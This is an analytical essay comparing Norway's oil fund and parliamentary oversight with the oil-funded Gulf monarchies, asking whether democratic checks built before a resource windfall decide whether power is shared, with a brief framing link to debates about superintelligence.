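# Democratic institutions before or after a resource windfall: Norway, the Gulf states and the argument about superintelligence

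## What is being compared, and what is it said to show?

Norway and the Arab monarchies of the Persian Gulf both earn large incomes from oil and gas and pass much of the money on to their citizens. They differ in who can remove the people in charge of that money. Norway had been a democracy for generations when prospectors found a giant oilfield off its coast in 1969. In the Gulf, oil money reached ruling families before any lasting parliament could control it. Political scientists have argued for decades over how oil affects politics, and the two cases are an obvious comparison. Some writers on artificial intelligence now extend the comparison to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

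Norwegians benefit from oil mostly through the state budget. The state puts its oil and gas revenue into the Government Pension Fund Global ("the Norwegian fund"), which invests it abroad. NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) gives the fund's value as 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, or nearly 4 million kroner for each of the country's about 5.6 million residents. Residents have no personal accounts in the fund, but withdrawals from it cover almost 20 percent of the government budget, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The fund in brief*, and so help pay for hospitals, schools and pensions. Parliament wrote the law that governs the fund, the finance ministry issues guidelines under that law, and voters who dislike the results can elect a different parliament.

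A Qatari citizen receives more, and more directly. B360 Nepal's *Qatar's Vast Wealth Helps It Host FIFA World Cup* lists tax-free incomes, well-paid government jobs, free health care and higher education, help with housing and money for newlyweds. The ruling Al Thani family and its advisers make the decisions, and no election can replace them. Qatar has elected members of its legislature, the Shura Council, only once, in 2021, and a referendum in November 2024 ended these elections. International IDEA's *Stability or Elections* quotes the emir as saying that the council "is not a representative parliament in a democratic system". Citizens of the United Arab Emirates are in much the same position.

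When people speak of Gulf states sharing oil wealth with the population, they usually mean the citizens. The *Country Report 2022* (2022) on Qatar points out that only about 13 percent of the country's residents are citizens, and that the foreigners who make up the rest do not get the free health care, schooling, water and electricity that citizens receive.

### Windfalls, rents and rentier states

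A windfall is a large gain in income that does not come from the work or taxes of the population. With oil, most of it is resource rent, which is the income left after the full cost of producing the resource, including a normal return on capital. Suppose a barrel sells for $70 and costs $20 to find, pump and ship, including the investors' normal profit. The rent is $50. If the price rises to $100 and the cost stays the same, the rent rises to $80 without any extra work. *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987) traces the idea back to Adam Smith, who held that high wages and profits cause high prices while high rent is a result of high prices, and to Alfred Marshall, who wrote of income from a "gift of nature".

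Every economy contains some rent, but a rentier state lives mainly on rents from outside its domestic economy rather than on taxing its people. The modern use of the term began with a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy, who meant regular payments to a state from foreign individuals, companies or governments, including canal tolls and pipeline fees as well as oil revenue. Most of the essay dealt with industry and growth. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Mahdavy observed only at the end that a government with this kind of income can expand without taxing its citizens, which leaves it less dependent on them and better able to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents.

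*The Rentier State* (Beblawi and Luciani, 1987) developed that observation into a theory of the Arab oil states. Giacomo Luciani distinguished production states, which tax an economy, from allocation states, which hand out income they receive from abroad. Hazem Beblawi's chapter set out the conditions for a rentier state more fully. Rents must predominate, and they must come from abroad, because a rent earned at home is only a transfer within an economy that must still produce something. A small part of society generates the income, the majority spends or distributes it, and the government is the main recipient. Beblawi estimated that oil provided more than 90 percent of budget revenue in the Arab oil states of the 1980s, while 2 to 3 percent of the labour force produced and distributed it.

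Norway fits this description only in part. All the state's petroleum revenue goes into the fund, according to the Norwegian Government's *The Government Pension Fund*, so the government is the recipient there too. But about four-fifths of the budget comes from other sources, chiefly taxes, so Norway is an oil state but not a rentier state. This is partly because its economy already produced other things and partly because of a political decision to spend the oil money slowly. "Rentier" is therefore a poor label for a cause, because whether a country with oil becomes a rentier state may itself depend on the institutions it had when the oil came in.

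Those institutions are called "checks" here, meaning bodies and procedures that can refuse, expose, reverse or punish a ruler's decisions, such as a parliament with budget power, courts, a free press and elections the ruler can lose. A body that is only consulted is not a check. VOA News' *Qataris say no to popular elections for legislature* (2024) reports that Qatar's Shura Council approves state policies and budgets but has no say over defence. Members who owe their seats to the emir are also badly placed to refuse him anything. It also matters how easily the incumbent, meaning the person or group that controls the government when the windfall arrives, can disable a check. Kuwait's elected National Assembly could question ministers and block laws until the emir dissolved it in May 2024.

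### Sharing wealth and sharing power

Sharing wealth means giving the population part of the windfall as services, jobs, subsidies or cash. Sharing power means giving the population an enforceable say over who controls the windfall and how it is used. In principle, a government can do both, either one alone, or neither.

| | Citizens can remove those who control the windfall | Citizens cannot remove them |
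|---|---|---|
| Much of the wealth reaches citizens | Norway | Qatar, United Arab Emirates, Kuwait |
| Little of the wealth reaches citizens | No clear case | Equatorial Guinea |

Equatorial Guinea began exporting oil in quantity in the 1990s under Teodoro Obiang, who took power in a coup in 1979 and has held it since. Average income rose to one of the highest levels in Africa while much of the population stayed poor. Voters cannot remove the Gulf monarchies in the cell above either, but far more of the oil money reaches the population there, though unevenly. In the early 1950s Kuwait's ruler, Abdullah al-Salim, began spreading oil money by having the state buy land from notable families at prices that Beblawi describes as hardly related to market value. Qatar and the Emirates later copied the system. These families gained the most, while a welfare state developed for everyone else.

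Researchers mostly use two scores to decide whether a country counts as a democracy. Polity2 runs from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). Its coders give a country democracy points and autocracy points based on how openly it chooses its chief executive, how far other institutions constrain that person, and how freely people can compete and take part in politics, then subtract the autocracy points from the democracy points. The V-Dem polyarchy index runs from 0 to 1 and combines ratings, largely by country experts, of five things: the share of adults with the right to vote, whether the top offices are elected, how clean the elections are, freedom of association and freedom of expression. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) gives Norway a score of 0.89 for 2025, the second highest in the world.

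Neither score measures who gets the money, so both bear only on the columns of the table. The polyarchy index also leaves out most of what courts and parliaments do between elections, which V-Dem rates in a separate liberal democracy index. In 2025 the United States lost 0.18 on the liberal index and 0.10 on the polyarchy index, mainly because media freedom declined and Congress failed to hold the executive to account. A study that uses polyarchy alone can miss the weakening of other checks in a country whose elections survive.

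The empty cell would hold a country whose voters control the windfall but see little of it. The candidates are oil and gas producers with real elections and considerable poverty. The V-Dem Institute's scores for 2025 are 0.79 for Trinidad and Tobago, 0.74 for Timor-Leste, 0.71 for Ghana and 0.50 for Nigeria. Trinidad and Tobago has spent heavily on education and fuel subsidies, so it belongs closer to Norway. Timor-Leste is poor, but its petroleum fund pays for most government spending. Ghana has produced oil commercially only since 2010, and too little to make many people rich however the state divides it.

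Nigeria comes closest to filling the cell. Ordinary Nigerians have received little of the oil money, and they voted out a sitting president in 2015. But Nigeria's score of 0.50 is only the middle of the scale, and it would be an overstatement to say that its voters have an enforceable say over oil revenue. The cell is probably best left blank, with Nigeria noted as a borderline case.

If there are truly no cases in which people had power over a windfall but received none of the wealth, then people with such power tend to get some of the wealth, but receiving wealth does not give people that power. Some of this pattern may come from how the cases are judged, since anyone who sees voters receive nothing will be tempted to conclude that they never had a real say.

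### Which came first

Norway and Kuwait make the cleanest pair for dates, because Kuwait went further than its neighbours in building an elected parliament.

| Norway | Kuwait |
|---|---|
| 1814: constitution | 1938: oil found |
| 1884: cabinet answers to parliament | 1938: elected council formed and dissolved |
| 1913: universal suffrage | 1946: first oil exports |
| 1969: major oilfield found | 1962: constitution |
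| 1971: oil production begins | 1963: first National Assembly elected |
| 1990: law creates the fund | 1976 and 1986: assembly suspended |
| 1996: first deposit in the fund | 2024: assembly dissolved |

Norway's constitution was 155 years old when the country discovered oil. Kuwait's constitution came 16 years after the country first exported oil. Al-Anba's *الذكرى الـ 64 لإقرار الدستور الحصن المنيع في مواجهة التحديات الداخلية والخارجية* (2026) marked its 64th anniversary that November. By the time Kuwait adopted the constitution, the ruler had been distributing oil money for about a decade, so the country was sharing its wealth before it made any lasting attempt to share power.

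The order is less clear than the two columns suggest, because a windfall has no single date of arrival. If we date it from the discovery of oil or the first exports, Kuwait had the money before it had an elected assembly. But the enormous sums came with the price rises of 1973 and 1974, when the constitution was eleven years old and an elected assembly was already sitting. The emir suspended the assembly in 1976. Anyone who argues from the order of events has to say which event counts as the windfall, and how old and strong an institution must be to count as a check.

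### The order claim

The comparison is meant to show that whether checks exist before a windfall determines whether power is shared along with the wealth (the "order claim"). Ajili and HasaniChenar (2022) make this claim explicitly for Norway and Saudi Arabia in *Rethinking the Rentier States and Democracy*. They argue that Norway's political system and political culture were democratic before the oil, so oil did not destroy its democracy. Saudi Arabia had neither, and the state used its oil income to suppress people. Ibn Saud had unified the kingdom only in 1932, and he signed the first oil concession in May 1933.

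Earlier work on rentier states was more cautious. In Smith and Waldner's summary, the case studies of the 1980s and 1990s linked oil to political stability in a broad sense but did not claim that oil caused autocracy, since all the states they covered had been autocratic long before. That reading leads fairly naturally to the order claim. If oil money helps whoever is in charge stay in charge under the existing rules, the rules in force when it arrives matter a great deal.

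The claim has a strong and a weak form, which people often run together. In the strong form, order decides the outcome. A country with working checks before the windfall will share power afterwards, and a country without them will not, for as long as the money lasts. One good counterexample would refute this, whether a country that lost solid checks because of the windfall or one that first acquired them while the oil was flowing. Possible counterexamples of the second kind include Mexico and Indonesia, long-standing dictatorships and major oil producers that, as Smith and Waldner note, both democratised at the end of the last century. Another is Venezuela, which became a lasting democracy in 1958, decades after its first oil exports, in an arrangement that oil revenue arguably paid for.

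A defender of the strong form can answer that Mexico's windfall was too small to count, or that Indonesia had some hidden check. Such replies may be correct in a given case. But they support the strong form only if the defender decides how large a windfall must be and how to measure a check before looking at how the country turned out, since otherwise any outcome can be made to fit.

In the weak form, checks built before a windfall make a country more likely to share power after it, compared with countries of similar income, region and history that lacked them. Mexico and Venezuela do not refute this, any more than a smoker who lives to ninety refutes the link between smoking and cancer. Evidence against it would have to come from many countries. It would count against the weak form if countries that built checks early and those that built them late fared equally well after a windfall, or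 if the gap between them disappeared once researchers controlled for wealth and state strength before oil.

The comparison could also fail because democracies tend to stay democratic and autocracies autocratic whether or not anyone finds oil. To show that order matters for windfalls in particular, one would have to find a wider gap in democracy between countries with and without early checks where there was a windfall than where there was none. Norway's case helps little here, because Sweden and Denmark had no comparable oil wealth and the V-Dem Institute scores them at 0.89 and 0.91, level with Norway. Those scores fit equally well with the view that old checks protected Norway from its oil and the view that the oil posed no threat.

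Among the Arab monarchies, Jordan and Morocco, which have little oil, score 0.28 and 0.26, while Oman, which has oil, scores 0.17. That gap is small next to the roughly 0.6 between Jordan and Norway, which suggests that most of the difference between Norway and the Gulf comes from something other than oil. The test is not clean, because foreign aid supports Jordan's budget, and Malik (2017) argues that aid and remittances should count as rents alongside oil. Smith and Waldner argue that any political curse of oil is overwhelmingly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. If they are right, the Gulf half of the comparison comes from the region where oil and autocracy are most closely linked, and generalising from it is risky.

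## What checks did Norway have before oil, and how did they govern the money?

### Institutions in place by 1969

The constitution of 1814 gave Norway's parliament, the Storting, control of taxes and public spending, a century and a half before the American company Phillips Petroleum struck oil at the Ekofisk field in late 1969. Norway passed from the Danish crown to the Swedish one that year, and for the next ninety years it shared a king with Sweden but kept its own parliament, courts and civil service. The king still chose the ministers and could delay laws.

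Since 1884, Norwegian governments have needed at least the tolerance of parliament to stay in office. Parliament had impeached the ministers for backing the king when he refused a constitutional amendment that it had passed three times. The impeachment court removed Prime Minister Christian August Selmer in 1884, and a few months later the king appointed Johan Sverdrup, who led the parliamentary majority.

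In 1814 the right to vote belonged to officials, farmers who owned or leased registered land, and townsmen with property. Nearly all men could vote from 1898, and women on equal terms from 1913. In 1905 parliament ended the union with Sweden, and voters approved the decision in a referendum by 368,208 to 184. The German occupation suspended these institutions from 1940 to 1945, but the same constitution, parliament and main parties returned afterwards.

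Elections alone would not have given parliament much control over an oil industry. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2011), in *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway*, stress that the country already had much else in place, including a capable state bureaucracy. They quote an article in The Economist that credits Norway's success to a free press, impartial courts, well-funded police and enough educated people to staff both an oil company and its regulator. Unions were another check because they had branches in all the large companies, later including the oil companies, so they knew about waste and corruption from the inside and were strong enough to object.

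The voting system may also have helped. Where each district elects one member, a party can win a majority with half the votes in half the districts, or a quarter of the electorate. Under proportional representation, which Norway adopted in 1919, a parliamentary majority requires the votes of about half the electorate. A plan to reserve oil money for a narrow group would therefore have needed the approval of parties that represented most of the country. Mehlum and colleagues support this reasoning with comparisons between countries, but nobody can test it on Norway alone.

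### The waterfall laws

Norway faced a smaller version of the oil question around 1900, when hydroelectric power made its waterfalls valuable and foreign investors began buying them from local landowners. In 1906 parliament hurriedly passed a law, soon nicknamed the "panic law", that required foreigners and most companies to get a licence (a concession) before buying a waterfall.

Further laws in 1909 and 1917 settled the terms. A private company could own and develop a waterfall for a fixed period, usually 60 to 80 years. When the licence ran out, the waterfall, the dams and the power station went to the state without payment, an arrangement called reversion. Licence holders also had to sell some of their power to local municipalities and the state. Opponents argued in court that reversion amounted to taking property without compensation, but a divided Supreme Court upheld it in 1918.

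The reasoning fits the definition of resource rent. Sixty years was long enough for investors to recover their costs and earn a normal profit, and after that the value of the falling water itself went to the public. Norway later offered private oil companies a similar bargain. They could do the work and profit from it, but only under a licence, for a limited time, and on conditions that parliament set. Oil was easier in one respect, because nobody owned the seabed and the state did not have to take it from private owners like the farmers who had owned the waterfalls.

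*Avoiding the resource curse?* describes Norwegian policy since 1900 as strong state regulation combined with a firm but pragmatic resource nationalism. The waterfall laws were part of this approach and to some extent prepared Norway for oil. It is hard to say how much, because Britain began licensing its part of the North Sea in 1964 under broadly similar rules without any such history.

### From a claim on the seabed to a state oil company

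In 1962 the oil company Phillips offered the Norwegian government $160,000 a month for exclusive rights to explore the seabed off Norway. The government refused to give one company the whole area. In May 1963 it claimed the continental shelf for the state, and the next month parliament passed a law that let the government license companies to look for oil and produce it. A Norwegian witness told the Oireachtas (2012), Ireland's parliament, that the law was only a few paragraphs long. Norway had no oil expertise, so it invited foreign companies in and set out to learn from them.

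Licensing began in 1965, after Norway and Britain agreed on a boundary. The government divided the open part of the shelf into numbered blocks and invited companies to apply. Officials chose among the applicants and negotiated terms, including how many wells a company had to drill, rather than auctioning the blocks to the highest bidder. The first round produced 22 licences covering 78 blocks. The companies got exclusive rights for a fixed period, and the state owned whatever lay under the seabed until they extracted it.

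The Ekofisk oil field meant that large sums of money were now at stake. The matter went to parliament's industry committee, led by Rolf Hellem, a railway worker from Narvik. According to Gjerde's *The 10 oil commandments*, Hellem read virtually everything he could find about oil. Committee members and civil servants travelled together to Britain, the United States and Canada to see how those countries managed the industry. On 7 June 1971 the committee presented ten principles, which Norwegians came to call the ten oil commandments.

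The first principle called for national supervision and control of all activity on the shelf. Others required the state to take part at every appropriate level and to set up its own oil company. Norway was to depend as little as possible on foreign crude oil, generally bring its petroleum ashore in Norway, and build new industry on it. Companies could not burn off usable gas except in short tests, and they had to take account of existing industries and the environment. The last two principles concerned special conditions in the far north and the effect of large discoveries on foreign policy. None of the ten dealt with how much of the revenue to save or spend, which Norway did not settle for another thirty years.

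On 14 June 1972, according to the industry association Offshore Norge, parliament voted to create a state oil company, Statoil, and a regulator, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate. A ministry made policy and awarded licences, the directorate collected data and enforced the rules, and Statoil operated commercially. On paper, this separation meant that the company with the most to gain from a decision did not also make it. An earlier commission had wanted the state company to be a holding company, but Trygve Bratteli's minority Labour government, as the Norwegian Petroleum Museum relates, insisted that Statoil look for oil and produce it itself.

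In 1973 Statoil claimed a large role in the pipelines from Ekofisk, and politicians asked which decisions belonged to its board and which to parliament. Gjerde's *Clarifying Statoil’s governance* describes a fairly painful argument that ended with a new article in the company's statutes. From then on, Statoil and the government had to report to parliament every year on the company's activities.

### Cutting Statoil down

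Statoil grew despite the reporting requirements. From 1973 the state gave it at least half of each new licence, and it received the income from those shares. By the early 1980s, forecasts that assumed high oil prices showed Statoil controlling as much as a third of government revenue by about 2000. According to Krogh's *Curbing the cash flow*, the Conservatives warned that it could become a "state within the state", with enough cash to waste society's resources and enough business to make other companies depend on it.

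The Conservatives won power in 1981 under Kåre Willoch and put two of their leading oil experts in charge of the oil ministry. Many of the ministry's civil servants welcomed them, because Statoil had repeatedly bypassed the ministry and won approval from politicians who had not seen its assessments. In 1982 the government appointed a commission led by a Supreme Court judge, Jens Christian Mellbye, with instructions so close to the Conservative programme that Labour called its report a "commissioned work". The commission unanimously recommended sending a large part of Statoil's income straight to the treasury and ending the company's power to veto decisions in its licences on its own.

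Labour opposed the plan most strongly, because it thought a weakened Statoil could not compete with the foreign oil companies. Statoil's management kept quiet in public, but people in the company called the plan an amputation when they spoke to the Labour newspaper Arbeiderbladet. Ministers in the governing coalition also resisted. The agriculture minister, Finn T. Isaksen of the Centre Party, had once been a Statoil director and wanted to limit what the company would lose. Arne Rettedal, a Conservative minister from Stavanger, where Statoil had its headquarters, asked Willoch to spare the licences the company already held.

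By March 1984 the government had a majority and could have forced the reform through. Labour then offered to negotiate, hoping to preserve the old agreement between the parties on oil policy. After four meetings in two weeks, they reached a compromise that followed the commission on nearly everything. The state would split Statoil's shares in its licences and hold one part itself, paying that part's costs and collecting its income. In the Gullfaks field, for example, Statoil's 85 percent became 12 percent, and the state took the other 73 percent. The exception was Statfjord, Statoil's richest field, where the company kept its full share.

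Krogh writes that parliament approved the reform unanimously on 8 June 1984, but Meland (2019), in *Clipping Statoil’s wings and the Statfjord effect*, writes that the small right-wing Progress Party voted against it. Either way, the two largest parties agreed to it, and later governments of both sides kept it.

The reform was meant to move money from Statoil to the state, but for a few years it did nearly the opposite. Statoil still had the cheap oil from Statfjord, while the state had taken over much of the cost of building expensive new fields. Then the oil price collapsed in 1986. Meland reports that almost no net cash from petroleum reached the treasury in 1988.

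The episode is still a fairly convincing example of checks working. Statoil was rich, had powerful allies and was growing fast, and parliament curbed it before it became too powerful to restrain. When its refinery at Mongstad ran about 6 billion kroner over budget in 1987, the scandal forced out the board and the chief executive. But the most important check was voters' ability to change the government, because the reform depended heavily on the 1981 election. Labour had defended Statoil throughout the 1970s while the Conservatives criticised it in parliament to little effect, and a Labour victory would probably have left the company as it was.

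### Spending before the money came

The same institutions did not stop Norway from overspending. In the mid-1970s the government expected large oil revenues and began spending them before they arrived. It borrowed abroad, subsidised struggling firms and hired many more public employees. Not all the borrowing was reckless. Mehlum and colleagues attribute the decade's trade deficits to investment in the oil industry, which later paid for them. But wages and prices ran so far ahead of those in competing countries that the government froze both in 1978.

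Prices then rose again, and so did spending. But oil fell from nearly $30 a barrel in late 1985 to about $10 by the following summer. Willoch proposed a higher petrol tax to help fill the gap in the budget, made it a question of confidence, and lost. The new Labour government under Gro Harlem Brundtland devalued the krone within days of taking office. A banking crisis followed. According to a Norwegian central bank speech published by the Bank for International Settlements, the downturn of the early 1990s was the country's deepest since the Second World War.

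An official commission suggested in 1983 that the state put its oil revenue into a fund abroad and spend only the return. Parliament created such a fund by law in 1990. It stayed empty for six years because the oil money went to cover a deficit in the rest of the budget. The state made the first deposit, of about 2 billion kroner, in 1996.

In *Learning by Failing*, a history based on government archives and public debate, the economic historian Einar Lie traces the fund to these earlier mistakes. His account complicates the usual story that wise institutions handled the oil well from the start. Norway had a constitution, courts and free elections before 1969, but only afterwards did it develop the state's direct share in oilfields, the fund and the spending rule, partly in response to failures. The old checks did not prevent those failures, but they made it possible to expose them, remove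 governments and change course without a political crisis. For the claim about order, this means that the early institutions that mattered were general ones, and the specialised ones could come later.

### Where the money goes now

The Norwegian state collects oil and gas money mainly through taxes and ownership. Oil companies pay the ordinary company tax of 22 percent and then a special tax of 71.8 percent on what is left after company tax. The combined rate on an extra krone of profit is therefore

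22% + 71.8% × (100% − 22%) = 78%.

Companies accept the 78 percent rate because the state also shares their costs. They can deduct investments from the special tax immediately, and the state refunds the tax value of their losses. The state in effect pays for most of an unsuccessful well and takes most of the profit from a successful one. A project that would earn a normal return without the tax should still be worth doing with it, and most of the tax falls on profit above that return.

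The state is also a direct partner in many fields, through the share it took from Statoil in 1985 and others it has acquired since. If the state owns 30 percent of a field that makes a profit of 100 kroner, it gets 30 kroner as owner. The companies pay 78 percent tax on the other 70, which is 54.60, so the state receives 84.60 in all. The state also owns about two-thirds of Statoil, renamed Equinor in 2018, and collects dividends from it.

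All this income then goes into the fund, which Norges Bank, the central bank, manages. Money can leave only as a transfer to the state budget that parliament has voted for, so ministers cannot use the fund as a second budget. Mehlum and colleagues think this arrangement matters a great deal, because everyone can see how much oil money comes in and how much the government spends each year. In Alaska, by contrast, the oil fund operates separately from the state's other budgets.

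The 2027 budget shows how the vote works. Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg presented the government's proposal on 7 October 2026, according to Stortinget's *Statsbudsjettet 2027* (2026). Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) reports that it would use 608.4 billion kroner from the fund, or 2.7 percent of the fund's value. Labour does not have a majority, so it had to bargain with the Socialist Left, Red and Centre parties. The deal they reached, which Labour presented with them on 25 November, added 7.4 billion kroner of oil money, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026). The parties also agreed to spend more on hospitals, public transport and dental care, and to lower the diesel tax.

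Mehlum and colleagues have a theory about why so much of the money goes to services. Suppose a windfall is worth 10,000 kroner per person. If the government uses it to cut taxes in proportion to income, someone with 80 percent of the average income gains 8,000 kroner. If it pays for services that everyone uses equally, the same person gets services worth 10,000. Most people earn less than the average, because a few high incomes pull the average up, so a majority should prefer the services.

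They did not test the theory, but they noted that public services and transfers to households had both grown as a share of the economy since 1970. They also pointed out in 2011 that Norway had the highest petrol price of any net oil exporter, even though voters disliked it. The diesel tax cut in the November deal suggests that politicians do not always resist that kind of pressure.

### The fiscal rule

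Parliament can legally take as much from the fund as it likes, but the fiscal rule holds it back. Under this 2001 guideline, yearly spending from the fund should, over time, match the expected real return (the return after inflation). The government first put that return at 4 percent. In 2017, after years of urging from the head of the central bank, it announced a cut to 3 percent. According to NewsInEnglish.no's *Bank boss had to alter annual address*, the announcement came only hours before he gave his annual speech on the economy.

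Take a fund worth 20,000 billion kroner. Three percent of that is 600 billion. If the fund earns a real return of 3 percent and parliament spends 600 billion, the fund keeps its purchasing power and can support the same spending next year. More generally, if F is the value at the start of the year, r the real return, P the new oil revenue and W the withdrawal, the value at the end of the year is

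F + rF + P − W.

When W equals rF, those two terms cancel and the fund grows by P. Norway then saves all its new oil revenue and spends only the return on its earlier savings. When the oil runs out, P falls to zero, but the return can still pay for public spending.

A fall in share prices causes more trouble. If the fund loses 20 percent, it is worth 16,000 billion kroner, and 3 percent of that is 480 billion. Sticking strictly to 3 percent would take 120 billion out of the budget in a single year, perhaps during a recession. The guideline therefore lets governments spread large changes over several years, and spend more than the expected return in bad times and less in good ones.

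That flexibility makes the rule easy to break, and withdrawals did exceed 4 percent in its early years. Mehlum and colleagues explain why the rule has still held up fairly well. On the day the government announced it in 2001, it also told the central bank to aim for a set rate of inflation. If politicians overspend, the bank has to raise interest rates, which raises mortgage payments. The parties know that voters notice this, even though they may not follow the fund's accounts.

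Norwegian parties also expect to lose power from time to time. Mehlum and colleagues count 15 changes of cabinet between 1970 and 2011, 13 of them between Labour and the centre-right. A party that breaks the rule in office sets a precedent for its opponents. The Progress Party long argued for spending more of the money, but the Natural Resource Governance Institute found that it moderated its position when it joined a coalition government in 2013.

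### Arguments about rising use of the fund

In *Fiscal policy in 2026*, the Norwegian government planned to use 579.4 billion kroner from the fund that year, which it expected to be 2.8 percent of the fund and 26.8 percent of state spending. That share of spending is well above the "almost 20 percent" in the fund manager's general introduction. In 2001 the fund paid for only about 3 percent of state spending.

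All of this growth can happen within the rule, because the rule ties spending to the size of the fund, not the size of the budget or the economy. Three percent of the fund was 370 billion kroner at the end of 2021, when the fund was worth about 12,300 billion, and 660 billion in September 2026, when it was worth about 22,000 billion. A government can stay under the limit every year and still come to depend on the fund for a much larger share of its spending.

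Unge Høyre's *Gjenopprett oljefondets funksjon* (2025), a proposal from the Conservative Party's youth wing, holds that politicians now treat 3 percent as the most they may spend. It argues that anything below that looks responsible, so politicians find it easier to pay for new programmes with oil money than to cut old ones. The Norwegian government's proposal for 2027 gives this complaint some support. The government wants withdrawals in a normal year to stay well below 3 percent so that it can spend more in a crisis, but it proposes to use 2.7 percent in 2027, when it expects unemployment of only 2.1 percent.

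Others have similar worries. In a 2026 survey for the OECD, Blöchliger and Jin attribute Norway's mildly expansionary policy to rising structural spending and continued withdrawals from the fund. The government's own advisory council on fiscal policy found in its February 2026 annual opinion that the 2026 budget relied on one-off revenues, according to MojaNorwegia's *Experts Criticize Norway's Budget. They Calculate How to Save 40 Billion Kroner* (2026).

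Economists also disagree about whether the rule has steadied the economy. Mehlum and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Norwegian governments generally cooled the economy in good times and stimulated it in bad ones. But Hilde Bjørnland and Leif Anders Thorsrud found that spending tended to rise with oil prices even with the rule in place, according to a 2018 article from the Economic Research Forum, a network of Middle East economists. An official commission that reviewed the rule in 2015 leaned towards the second view. According to the Norwegian government's English summary, the rule had let spending of oil money rise gradually, but this added to demand when the oil industry was already booming.

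Kagge's *Korrigerte sider fra Alternativt statsbudsjett 4 opplag* (2025), a set of corrected pages from a book on an alternative state budget, makes a broader criticism. It argues that easy money has weakened the rewards for work and competition, so that lobbying for favours can be as profitable as running a good business. It estimates that falling capital productivity in the economy outside oil costs Norway nearly as much each year as the fund contributes. But the estimate does not show how much of that decline comes from the oil money, and productivity growth has also slowed in many rich countries without an oil fund.

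None of these critics claims that Norwegians have lost control of the fund. UCLA Luskin's *Can Norway Keep Its Democratic Edge Amid Rising Inequality?* (2025) summarises an international governance index in which Norway's democratic accountability remains remarkably high, although trust in institutions has fallen and inequality has risen. Sharing power over a windfall doesn't guarantee that a country will use it well, but the complaints about overspending concern decisions by elected politicians, whom voters can remove.

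### Copying Norway

Many countries have asked Norway for advice, and most often they want to copy its oil fund. Steinar Holden, a University of Oslo economist who has written about how Norway avoided the resource curse, is cautious about copying it. Norway already had well-functioning democratic institutions and a competent administration when it found oil, and a government without them can pass the same fund law and then ignore it.

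Mehlum and colleagues are cautious for similar reasons. They think the fund works because most Norwegians prefer public services to tax cuts, care about later generations, and trust the government to look after the money. They argue that many poor countries lack all three conditions. People who need food or medicine now have good reason to object to saving for their grandchildren, and those who expect officials to steal the savings would reasonably rather have the cash.

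This caution partly supports the order claim, since it makes institutions that predate the oil part of the explanation. But besides being an old democracy, Norway by 1969 was an industrial country with good schools, strong unions and little corruption. Its oil also lay far out at sea, where Mehlum and colleagues note that it is harder for rebels and thieves to reach. Any of these could have helped, and we cannot separate their effects using one country's history.

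*Will good governance cure the resource curse*, from Norway's development agency Norad, quotes the researcher Paul Stevens as joking that anyone who wants to repeat the Norwegian experience must "start with 4,5 million Norwegians". In a paper on lessons for new producers, Norad says Norway was lucky to be largely self-sufficient in hydropower when it discovered oil, because it could sell most of its petroleum abroad without leaving its own people short of energy.

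## What checks did the Gulf states have before oil, and what happened to them?

### Merchants, tribes and rival relatives

Around 1900 the rulers of Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar and Dubai had little money of their own. Their towns depended on pearls, shipping and trade. Lienhardt's *Disorientations* describes old Kuwait as a place where the sheikhs kept order and the merchants made the wealth. A ruler collected customs duties and a tax on pearling, and borrowed from merchants when this revenue ran short. *The Balancing Powers in Kuwait in the 1938 Majlis Movement* (Alebrahim, 2021) reports that the pearl tax still supplied a third of the Kuwaiti government's revenue in 1938.

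Merchants also had influence when members of a ruling family competed for power. No fixed rule decided which son, brother or cousin should succeed a ruler, and Kamrava, Nonneman and colleagues (2016) point out that both rulers and their challengers needed merchants as allies. In return for their support, merchants got a part in running the state.

The merchants' strongest threat was to leave. A pearl merchant's wealth consisted of boats, crews and credit, and he could take most of it to another port. In 1910 Kuwait's ruler, Mubarak al-Sabah, raised taxes and stopped the pearling fleet from sailing because he wanted the men for a war. Several of the richest pearl merchants moved to Bahrain. Mubarak dropped the taxes and asked them to come back, and most did. Tribes could move too. Lienhardt, who did fieldwork in the Gulf in the 1950s, found that such moves between sheikhdoms had long shaped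 alliances and even led to new sheikhdoms. Britain recognized Muhammad bin Thani as ruler of Qatar in 1868, but according to *The Ties that Bind* he still had to pay the tribes around Doha for their support.

Kuwait also had a tradition of consultation. The families who settled there in the eighteenth century chose Sabah bin Jabir as their leader on condition that he consult them. The custom lasted until 1896, when Mubarak killed two of his brothers and took power. *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (Crystal, 1990) quotes a British observer who described Mubarak's rule as "personal and absolute", with slaves in charge of most departments and no executive power even for his sons. So consultation had broken down decades before anyone found oil in Kuwait. The merchants still had economic leverage, though, and they used it to force Mubarak to back down in 1910.

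These arrangements were checks of a kind, because merchants could refuse a ruler money or punish him by leaving. But no written rule protected the arrangements, and they served few people. Many pearl divers could not leave because they owed money to their captains, and some were slaves. Lienhardt found that upheavals in the sheikhdoms had never changed the system of government, only the ruler.

### Payments to one man

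The merchants lost most of their leverage in the 1930s, partly for reasons unrelated to oil. Japanese cultured pearls and the world depression ruined the pearl trade, leaving merchants with little for a ruler to tax or borrow. Kuwait also suffered from a Saudi trade embargo that lasted almost two decades, according to Qatar Digital Library's *Kuwait's Majlis Movement*.

Meanwhile the rulers found other sources of income. In 1934 Ahmad al-Jabir, Kuwait's ruler since 1921, granted an oil concession to the British-American Kuwait Oil Company. According to Fanack's *Mubarak Al-Sabah and the British Protectorate 1896-1950*, this gave him a regular income besides the merchants' taxes 12 years before Kuwait exported any oil. Rulers were also paid for landing rights on the air route to India. *A British Balancing Act* (Cecil 2022), an undergraduate thesis based on British colonial files, reports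 that Britain made these agreements with the ruler alone. Ahmad kept most of the money and gave his relatives a fraction, so rival branches of the family came to depend on him too.

Britain was already dealing with single rulers in the Gulf before oil. Al Youha argues that Britain's nineteenth-century treaties with Gulf sheikhs ended a system in which sheikhs could divide authority among themselves, and replaced it with a single indivisible sovereignty. According to MERIP's *Oil, Gas and the Future of Arab Gulf Countries* (1997), the monarchies also came to rely on foreign states for their defence instead of groups at home. A ruler who could count on the British navy to protect him had less reason to bargain with tribes and merchants for fighting men.

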